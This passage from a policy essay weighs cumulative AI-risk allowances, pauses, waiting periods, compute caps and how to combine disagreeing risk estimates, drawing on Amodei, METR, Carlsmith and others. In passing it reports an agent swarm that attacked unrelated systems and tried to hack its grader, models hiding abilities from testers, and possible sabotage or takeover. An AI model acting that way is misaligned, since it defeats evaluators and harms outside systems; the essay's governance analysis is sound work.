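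Amodei also argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on developers' choices, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The chance of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and tests. The chance of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well the developer can see what the model is doing, and whether the developer will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

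This is a good argument against treating risk as fixed, but risk can vary under an allowance. If developers made better choices, assessors would add less to the running total each month. At 0.001% a month, a 1% allowance would last 83 years. So if Amodei is right about what good choices can achieve, an automatic halt would probably never happen, and a confident developer would lose little by agreeing to one. The developer could still object that careless rivals might use up a shared allowance, or that pessimistic assessors might overstate the risk.

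Critics doubt that good choices are enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts they are but doesn't argue for it, and says Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if the claim is true. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

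Amodei does want development to slow down, for two reasons given in the September essay. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

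Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the failures that would make AI dangerous. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn far more from studying them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

People mean different things by slowing down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Pacing in that sense would prevent progress from accelerating without slowing it below its present speed, so a society could still use up its allowance.

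### Restarting from a worse position

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a pause could leave the world worse off when it ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. An earlier essay by Leicht lists advantages of the present: few AI chips are unused, several developers compete, and democracies control the supply chain for advanced chips. After a pause, the world might have none of these advantages.

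Leicht argues that a pause could make AI development harder to monitor, in a reply printed with the forum post *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*. Monitoring works today because frontier training needs enormous data centres, which investors are funding because they expect rapid progress. A pause would hit AI companies hard, and some of their chips would go to other uses. But people would now know that advanced AI is possible, so well-funded groups would look for other ways to build it, perhaps choosing methods that need fewer chips and are easier to hide. A government might also lead the next attempt.

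An automatic rule is especially prone to this problem because the halt begins whenever the total reaches its limit, even if that is a bad time to stop. A government using its judgement could wait until inspectors were ready or a treaty was in force, though it could also postpone the halt indefinitely.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that Leicht treats a pause as drawing a new future at random, when its purpose is to improve the future by buying time. Leicht accepts that the earlier essay didn't develop this part of the argument well. The post also argues that unused chips matter less than the acceleration that will come when AI research no longer needs people, and that control of the supply chain matters little if the race ends in human extinction. Leicht expects any pause that politicians pass to be badly designed, for example without limits on chip exports. The post responds that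 campaigners strong enough to popularise a pause could probably influence its design too. A reader comments that a US bill to stop data-centre construction already includes a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to countries without similar protections.

The researcher Katja Grace thinks people worry far too much about stopping for too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she writes that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that society is unlikely to forget about a technology as valuable as AI. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. Her argument works better against the worry about a permanent halt than against Leicht, who expects people to restart and worries about who will do it and how.

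### When a delay is worth its cost

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a way to compare the danger of continuing with the harm of waiting. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts with an ideal case in which everyone stops and restarts at the right time. Even then, some people die before safe superintelligence could help them. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year.

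Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both of these risks. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The low end applies to someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation, and the high end to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this reduction for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

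Carlsmith's test supports a long delay when the danger ahead is large. In Gan's pessimistic scenario, an early 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. That 60-point reduction is 60 times the higher requirement. But if the remaining danger were only 0.5%, eliminating it entirely would justify a delay of at most five years under the 0.1-point requirement. A 1% allowance could run out in either situation.

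For the same reason, Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof of safety, or near-total agreement among experts, before a restart. Such a standard could prolong a halt after the yearly gain in safety no longer justified waiting. MIRI's conditions for ending its moratorium are open to this objection.

Carlsmith expects international halts to be hard to maintain because algorithms keep improving. At recent rates of improvement, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could hold for at least a few years. Stronger inspection might hold for longer, but it could also give whoever ran it a dangerous amount of power.

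Carlsmith still wants governments to build the ability to stop AI development, and he supports serious efforts to slow dangerous development. At each stage, he would apply new safety requirements that developers have a way to meet, and he would let the standards change as evidence came in about the benefits and drawbacks of waiting. An automatic halt could fit that approach if its restart condition allowed those benefits and drawbacks to be weighed.

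### Waiting periods before a model can help build the next one

Amodei's main proposal for slowing AI is a waiting period. After training a much more capable frontier model, a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

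The rule targets a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up research, which produces a still better model sooner. But researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In 60 days with the previous model, researchers do work that would take 54 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by only six days. If the two models made research 5 and 10 times as fast, the same wait would delay them by 30 days. A waiting period therefore delays research more when each model is a large improvement on the last.

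Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

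Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

A longer wait would do more. Lifland and colleagues suggest that, for AI research, developers should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before it helped build its successor, which would give society time to react. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development would have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to slow progress very little.

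To enforce a wait, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some practice. They would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop those exemptions if companies exploited them.

### Caps on compute for capability research

A government could also limit how much compute a company spends on making its models more capable. With less compute, researchers can run fewer experiments, generate less training data and train fewer new models. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or do safety research. In a sample plan from Larsen and Dean, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

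Under the plan, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and which model it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs counted as capability research. Work for customers would also count if the company later trained on the results. An outside auditor would check the published totals.

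Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, then in a little over 12 months 15% of it will equal 64% of today's total, which is the amount the company now uses for capability research. The cap therefore holds research down only temporarily, unless the government lowers the percentage as companies buy more chips.

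The AI Futures Project's estimates differ greatly between measures:

| Measure | Main assumption | What it delays | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | All other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Applies throughout the acceleration | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Covers every improvement from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
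| 15% cap on capability compute | Begins in January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

A six-week delay to one training run gains an estimated two to three days, presumably because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even several times that would be a small gain.

The cap delays progress the most, but perhaps not when delay is most valuable. Lifland and colleagues find that a cap at a fixed share of compute slows progress mainly at lower capability levels, when the danger is smaller and models are less useful for safety research. A rule against using new models for research has more effect later, so the cap and the rule would work well together, although Leicht warns that companies could game limits on compute fairly easily. Larsen and Dean say that their year is probably not enough to prevent an AI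 takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

### Slower progress still uses up a fixed total

Suppose that, in the worked example, a waiting period and a compute cap together halve the monthly risk from frontier training and research, from 0.05% to 0.025%. Total monthly risk then falls from 0.10% to 0.075%, and a new 1% allowance lasts just over 13 months instead of ten. If the slowdown starts only when the allowance runs out, cumulative risk a year later is about 1.9%, compared with 2.2% at full speed and 1.6% under a full stop.

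Slower progress can even raise total risk. Suppose reaching the next major level of capability takes 12 months at full speed or 24 at half speed, and the frontier risk depends only on how far capability rises. The total risk is 1.2% at full speed (12 × 0.10%) and 1.8% at half speed (24 × 0.075%), because existing models and outside actors have an extra year to cause a catastrophe. For the slower route to be safer, safety gains from the extra year have to reduce the total by more than 0.6 percentage points. This seems plausible if stronger models are much more dangerous than the example assumes, but slowing down doesn't guarantee it.

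Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalls comparing Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. In his view, a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop the car. Häggström also calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, 14-day waits would delay that loss by at most 84 days. His figure is higher than Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days because it assumes nothing advances during each wait.

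Supporters of slowing down could answer that the car is also carrying patients to hospital, and that other cars will keep going if it stops. Those are reasons to accept more than 1% risk, and a society may find them convincing. But it would then have to say how much more it accepts, because slowing down without a new limit replaces a fixed total with an open-ended one.

### Who gains from discretion

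Whoever decides each month whether to continue will face pressure from companies that profit from continuing. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be reconciled, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Giving the decision to outside assessors would help, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI companies to press the assessors for low risk estimates and think it is hard to build an institution that can resist.

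Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a similar argument about rules that let a company proceed once it has convinced auditors that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while the company pushed for approval. Westover expects this to lead to officially approved but dangerous development. He prefers to slow down well before the danger point, because a last-minute attempt to slow down may be less effective than expected.

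These are good reasons to distrust discretion, but an automatic halt depends on judgement too, because assessors must estimate the risk that goes into the total. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and would still rather have the government make them than the companies. The advantage of an automatic rule is that people choose the limit and the consequences before they know which company's product is at stake.

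### What would count as a reason to stop

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition is hard to meet, because safe AI could be possible in principle even if current work is far too dangerous. The condition also doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind. Carlsmith gives a more usable test, which is to hold back as long as each further year adds enough safety to outweigh the downsides of waiting. Leicht would slow down when progress threatened to overwhelm the institutions that have to control it. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* asks what people with such views would do if they later concluded that only a global pause could make the risk acceptable.

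Supporters of stopping disagree about how much rivals matter. Lifland thinks the present danger already justifies a pause, but would resume development as slowly as possible if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. For someone who accepts a cumulative allowance, using it up is reason enough to stop, even without new evidence of danger.

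A society that prefers a fresh decision to an automatic halt still has to choose what happens while it decides. If frontier work continues, deadlock has the same effect as a vote to carry on, and companies benefit from delay. If work stops until the decision-makers publish their reasons for continuing and set a new limit, companies have a reason to want a quick answer, and the public can see how much extra risk it is taking.

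## Declaring exhaustion when risk estimates disagree

Under a halting rule, someone has to announce that the running total has reached the limit. The worked example assumed a total of 0.95%, but real assessors would have to estimate it and could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, while Scher and colleagues start from around a 10% chance of human extinction.

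### Why there is no rate to look up

A car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because none has happened. A clean record mainly rules out very high risks. If the monthly risk never changed, 48 months without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence only that it was below about 6%. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 0.1% would take 250 years without a catastrophe.

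The monthly risk changes because developers keep releasing stronger models, so last year's safe months are weak evidence about next year's risk. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any record that people can consult contains no such events, however likely they were.

Assessors therefore have to combine mathematical models, tests and judgement. A model such as Gan's can show how risk would build up under given assumptions, but somebody has to choose those assumptions. Tests can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) points out that test results put a lower bound on what a system can do, because users may later get more out of it and the system may hide its abilities from testers.

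Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, but it can be weak evidence. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample size, framing and granularity of the questions were problems, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

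Consulting more experts wouldn't necessarily help, since they may all be relying on the same few tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and attributes it to the speed of technological change.

### Three assessors and one allowance

Suppose a society has a risk allowance of 1% and asks three equally qualified assessors how much risk it has taken on in the first ten months. They answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%. By the first estimate, nine-tenths of the allowance is left, but by the third, the society has used ten times its allowance. It would carry on under a permissive reading of these estimates and stop under a cautious one.

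Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because there are several ways to average:

- The median, or middle estimate, is 1%.
- The geometric mean, the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, is also 1%.
- The arithmetic mean is (0.1% + 1% + 10%) ÷ 3, or 3.7%.

The arithmetic mean is right if you think each of the three assessors is equally likely to be correct. Their estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% then get equal weight, which puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3.7%. The geometric mean, which is 1%, makes more sense if all three are measuring the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

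The averages also differ in how easily one assessor can move them. If the most optimistic assessor lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric mean falls from 1% to 0.2% and most of the allowance becomes available again, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. If the most pessimistic assessor instead raises their estimate from 10% to 50%, the arithmetic mean rises to 17%, but the geometric mean rises only to 1.7%. The median stays at 1% in both cases, which makes it the hardest to manipulate, but it doesn't reflect how much higher the risk would be if the pessimist were right.

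Ten safe months provide little evidence about which assessor is right, since the probability that the most pessimistic one is right falls only from 33% to 31%.

### What could trigger the halt

Suppose each assessor's estimate built up steadily over the ten months, at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% a month. The date of the halt then depends almost entirely on how the rule combines them:

| What triggers the halt | When the halt begins |
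| --- | --- |
| The highest estimate reaches 1% | After 1 month |
| The arithmetic mean reaches 1% | After 2.7 months |
| The median or geometric mean reaches 1% | After 10 months |
| Two of the three assessors vote that the allowance has run out | After 10 months |
| All three vote that it has run out | After 100 months |

A trigger based on an upper bound, such as the highest credible estimate, protects best against a missed danger. It also rewards developers for research that reduces uncertainty, because a narrower range of estimates makes the allowance last longer. But if scientists understand very little, the upper bound may exceed 1% on the first day, and the society could never use its allowance.

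A panel vote is easier to explain to the public than an average, and it produces a clear decision. But it loses information, because an assessor who thinks the total is 1.01% has the same vote as one who thinks it is 10%. In the example, the choice between a majority and a unanimous vote moves the start of the halt by seven and a half years. Whoever picks the panel and its voting rule therefore has much of the power over when the halt begins.

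The rule could instead use an observable proxy, such as how much compute a company uses for AI research or how fast its models improve. Anyone with access can check a proxy without estimating the chance of catastrophe. But someone still has to decide which reading of the proxy corresponds to a 1% risk, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about that too, although they can at least have the argument in advance.

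### How sure to be before halting

Assessors will rarely be certain that the allowance has run out, so the rule needs to say how sure is sure enough. The answer depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of a needless halt, ordered while some allowance remains, and M the cost of a missed one, when work continues after the allowance has run out. If p is the probability that it has run out:

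expected cost of halting = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of continuing = p × M

Halting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed halt is nine times as bad as a needless one, the society should stop once the chance that its allowance has run out reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. It should do so even though there is still a 90% chance that some allowance is left.

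Someone equally confident in the three assessors would put the probability of exhaustion at about one third after the first month, two thirds after the tenth and 100% after the hundredth. The costs therefore determine which assessor the society follows. If M is more than twice F, the trigger is below one third, and the society halts when the pessimist declares exhaustion. If F is more than twice M, it waits until the optimist does. Between those ratios, it follows the middle assessor.

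The same formula shows what people assume when they argue about the burden of proof. A developer might say that work should continue until assessors are 95% sure the allowance has run out. That standard makes sense only if a needless halt is 19 times as bad as a missed one. A critic who wants the developer to show with 95% confidence that some allowance remains assumes the reverse. Requiring only that exhaustion be more likely than not treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

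For catastrophic risk, a missed halt seems much worse than a needless one, at least when the halt is short and easy to lift. This favours a low threshold for declaring exhaustion and puts most of the burden on the developer. If the developer refuses to show assessors something relevant, the assessors should assume that the missing evidence points towards exhaustion. Otherwise the developer could make the allowance last longer by withholding evidence.

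### Why people disagree about the two costs

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Leicht and Amodei worry that a halt would leave authoritarian states or careless developers in the lead, which makes F large. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to be disastrous if anyone builds it with present methods, which makes M enormous and F small by comparison. M is small for someone who believes good choices can make the risk very small.

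Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Under Carlsmith's test, one person equates a year's delay with 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk, and another, with different values, equates it with 1 point. Suppose that frontier work is harmless while the allowance is intact, but that another year of work adds 6 percentage points of risk once it has run out. F is then 0.1 for the first person and 1 for the second. Even a justified halt delays the benefits of AI, so M is 6 minus the harm from the delay, which is 5.9 for the first person and 5 for the second. The first person should halt once the probability of exhaustion passes 1.7%, and the second only once it passes 17%.

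If another year of work would add only 0.6 points, the first person's trigger rises to 17%. The second person would not halt even if they were certain that the allowance had run out, because the delay would do more harm than it prevented. They don't really accept the allowance as a limit, and better risk assessment would not change that.

A company's own losses also differ from society's. Suppose M is nine times F for society, and the company would bear all of the loss from a needless halt but only a hundredth of the loss from a missed one. If it considered only its own losses, it would keep working until it was 92% sure that the allowance had run out, instead of stopping at the 10% that society's losses would justify. It could therefore stop far too late even if its staff were honest about the evidence.

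### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Experts also disagree about triggers that are much easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe. In 2026 they disagreed about whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's frontier safety framework, sets a capability threshold for automated research. A company reaches it if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

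Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier version of its policy could be read as referring to either a doubling of the rate of progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity, and reworded it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress means improving algorithms two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so in a simple model their work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed today is roughly ten times. By that estimate, the threshold would have been five times lower if the old wording meant doubling productivity than if it meant doubling progress.

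In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

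In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The threshold would therefore have counted as uncrossed under a majority vote, but "plausible" would probably have been enough to declare it crossed under a rule requiring only a 10% probability.

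### METR's November assessment

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. On 5 November it published its main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

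Reasonable changes to the method moved the result to either side of the threshold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe should differ much more than these, which describe something that has already happened and that researchers can measure with repeated tests.

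Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the disagreement.

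A society could accept a declaration of exhaustion based on secret evidence if it trusted the assessors who had seen it, but it would be unwise to let the company decide what those assessors may see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions and wants the US Congress to obtain the full report. That would show the evidence to a public body without giving it to rivals.

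Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She interpreted the public report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days after her post, Anthropic declared the threshold met, but for a different reason.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic made the declaration on 10 November in a filing for its stock-market listing. It based its finding that it met the threshold on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both can be true, since one document concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

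A good reason to count expected progress is that much of the evidence is, in the filing's words, "derived from lagging indicators." By the time test scores show that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened. In an earlier amendment to the same filing, the company admitted that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. This delay is a worse problem for a risk allowance, because assessors can't undo last year's danger when they discover it this year.

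But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Recent forecasts in this field have also been poor. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

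Anthropic gave up little in the short term by declaring the threshold met. Under its policy, meeting the threshold leads to extensive logging of AI development, ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and further risk reports, but not a halt. If the declaration had stopped frontier training, the company would have had a strong reason to emphasise the 1.4 estimate over the 1.9.

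METR's estimate is a better measurement of acceleration, but even people who accept it disagree widely about the danger. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause, while many others remain sceptical.

### Whether risk assessments can block anything

Westover expects safety-case rules to let dangerous models through, partly because auditors are unlikely to find strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. Without a clear standard, auditors may also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

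The argument applies more strongly to an allowance that stays open until assessors prove it exhausted. If they can't find strong evidence of danger, they add little to the running total, and the halt never comes. A low trigger helps because assessors then need to establish only a 10% chance of exhaustion, but a company can still avoid the halt by persuading them to report 5%.

Westover also fears that safety-case rules discourage companies from looking for danger. A company that thinks a bad result would stop its work may avoid releasing a model or running it on tests where it might misbehave, such as simulated cyberattacks. Assessors would then have less evidence and might mistake the lack of bad results for safety. An allowance could reduce this problem by counting more risk against it for an untested model than for a tested one with known flaws.

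He would rather use restrictions that don't require a risk estimate. One would ban companies from using models made in the last six months for AI research. Another would ban the use of any model made after January 2026 for that purpose. A third would cap compute for AI research at zero or at 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026.

Collman and colleagues share Westover's alarm but want more numbers. In the MIRI essay, they reviewed the frameworks of five developers, published between December 2023 and March 2025, and accused the developers of unreasonable confidence. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or included a process for estimating probabilities. They concentrated on dangers the companies had identified and did little to address dangers nobody had thought of. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because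 it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough, but it also promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat.

Some of this criticism is out of date. Anthropic's current policy requires regular reports on the overall level of risk, and outsiders review these reports. Anthropic also admits in the policy that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". The policy still doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

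Collman and colleagues think companies should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more. A guess of between 0.1% and 10% would look embarrassingly vague, but the public would learn that the company could not rule out 10%. A company that instead calls a model "appropriate" for its current safeguards conceals that. Politicians and journalists may quote the midpoint and forget the range, so a halting rule should use the whole range, as the F/(F + M) test does.

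Westover's restrictions also require judgement, because a six-month delay and a cap of zero would have very different effects, and choosing between them requires some view of how dangerous AI research is. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters for choosing the pace of development, and wants a science of it. He thinks recent security failures and the Hugging Face incident are already enough evidence that development at maximum speed isn't safe. That is a risk assessment too, though a much less demanding one than deciding whether the total risk has reached 0.9% or 1.1%.

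A government that lets frontier work continue because the figures are too uncertain is acting as if the probability of exhaustion were below F/(F + M), whether or not anyone has calculated that probability. If its assessors can't agree, the government could require them to publish their separate estimates by a fixed date. Until they do, it could apply a simple restriction, such as Westover's six-month delay.

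## Warning bands or a single hard limit

Even if assessors agreed on the running total, a society would still have to decide when to act on it. Under a single hard limit, nothing changes until the total reaches 1%, and then everything the rule covers has to stop. Warning bands are ranges below the limit in which preset restrictions apply. The restrictions get stricter as the total rises, so most frontier work has ended by the time the allowance runs out.

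A single hard limit is simpler than warning bands and gives companies only one number to dispute. But a halt takes time, because companies have to shut down training runs and inspectors have to confirm that the chips are idle, and risk keeps accumulating in the meantime.

### How much of the allowance a halt uses up

Westover compares waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected. The comparison exaggerates the harm of overshooting a 1% allowance, since a total risk of 1.1% is only slightly worse than 1%. But stopping takes time, and the risk that accumulates during that time is easy to calculate.

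If a halt takes T months to complete and the monthly risk is r, restrictions must begin while this much of the allowance is left:

reserve = r × T

At 0.10% a month, a three-month halt adds 0.3% to the total, so it has to begin when the total reaches 0.7% to stay within a 1% limit. If it begins at 1%, the total reaches 1.3% by the time it ends.

The reserve must also cover measurement delays. If the published total is always a month old, the true total is 0.1 percentage points higher, and the reserve rises to 0.4%. Rising risk matters more. If monthly risk went from 0.10% to 0.20% to 0.40% during the three months, the halt would use up 0.7%. In Gan's pessimistic scenario, risk starts at about 0.5% a month, so a three-month halt would use up at least 1.5%, which is more than the whole allowance.

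Shortening the time it takes to stop helps as much as lowering the risk. If companies could stop safely in one month, they would need a reserve of only 0.1% and could work at full speed for two months longer, which gives them a reason to practise stopping.

This reserve covers only the halt itself. In the worked example, models in use and outside actors still add 0.05% a month after frontier work ends, so keeping the total within 1% for another year would require reserving a further 0.6%. Warning bands can therefore allow a halt to finish on time, but they can't guarantee that the total stays under the limit afterwards.

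### Traffic lights for earthquakes

Fracking means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to release gas, and it sometimes sets off earthquakes. Many regulators manage the danger with traffic-light rules, which combine a warning band with a hard limit. In England, a tremor of magnitude 0.0 turned the light amber, and the company had to lower the pressure in the well. (The scale is logarithmic, so zero is still a tremor.) A tremor of 0.5 turned the light red. The company then had to stop pumping for at least 18 hours, and could restart once tremors had subsided below 0.5.

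*High-Resolution Imaging of the ML 2.9 August 2019 Earthquake in Lancashire* (Kettlety, Verdon and colleagues, 2020) calls the English limits the most conservative in the world for fracking or any comparable activity. In the Fox Creek area of Alberta, the red light is at magnitude 4. By the measure that Clarke et al. (2019) use, an earthquake of that size is more than 175,000 times as large as one at the English limit.

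The English rules failed at Preston New Road in Lancashire. Between 15 and 21 August 2019, the company Cuadrilla fracked six sections of a well without a tremor above 0.0. A few hours after it finished the sixth, a tremor of 1.6 took the light straight from green to red. Cuadrilla waited, then fracked a seventh section on 23 August with about half as much fluid. Again, no tremor exceeded 0.0 during pumping. But tremors of 1.1, 2.1 and 2.9 followed over the next three days, the last more than 60 hours after pumping ended. The British Geological Survey's *Induced seismicity update at Preston New Road, Lancashire* (2019) rated the intensity of the 2.9 tremor as "slightly damaging".

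Such delays are fairly common. Verdon and Bommer (2020), in *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue*, examined 35 sequences of fracking earthquakes in four countries. In 26% of them, magnitudes kept rising after pumping stopped, by as much as 1.6 units. Verdon and Bommer therefore advise regulators to set the red light 2 to 2.5 units below the magnitude they want to avoid. That is a large margin, since an earthquake two units larger releases about 1,000 times as much energy. It may be larger than most wells need, because researchers mostly publish data on problematic wells.

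AI could have similar delays. A company might stop training on the day its model fails a safety test, yet someone could steal the model or find a serious flaw in it months later. Bands based on test results could also fail to give warning if each new model is much more capable than the last, because one model may be well within the green band and its successor well into the red.

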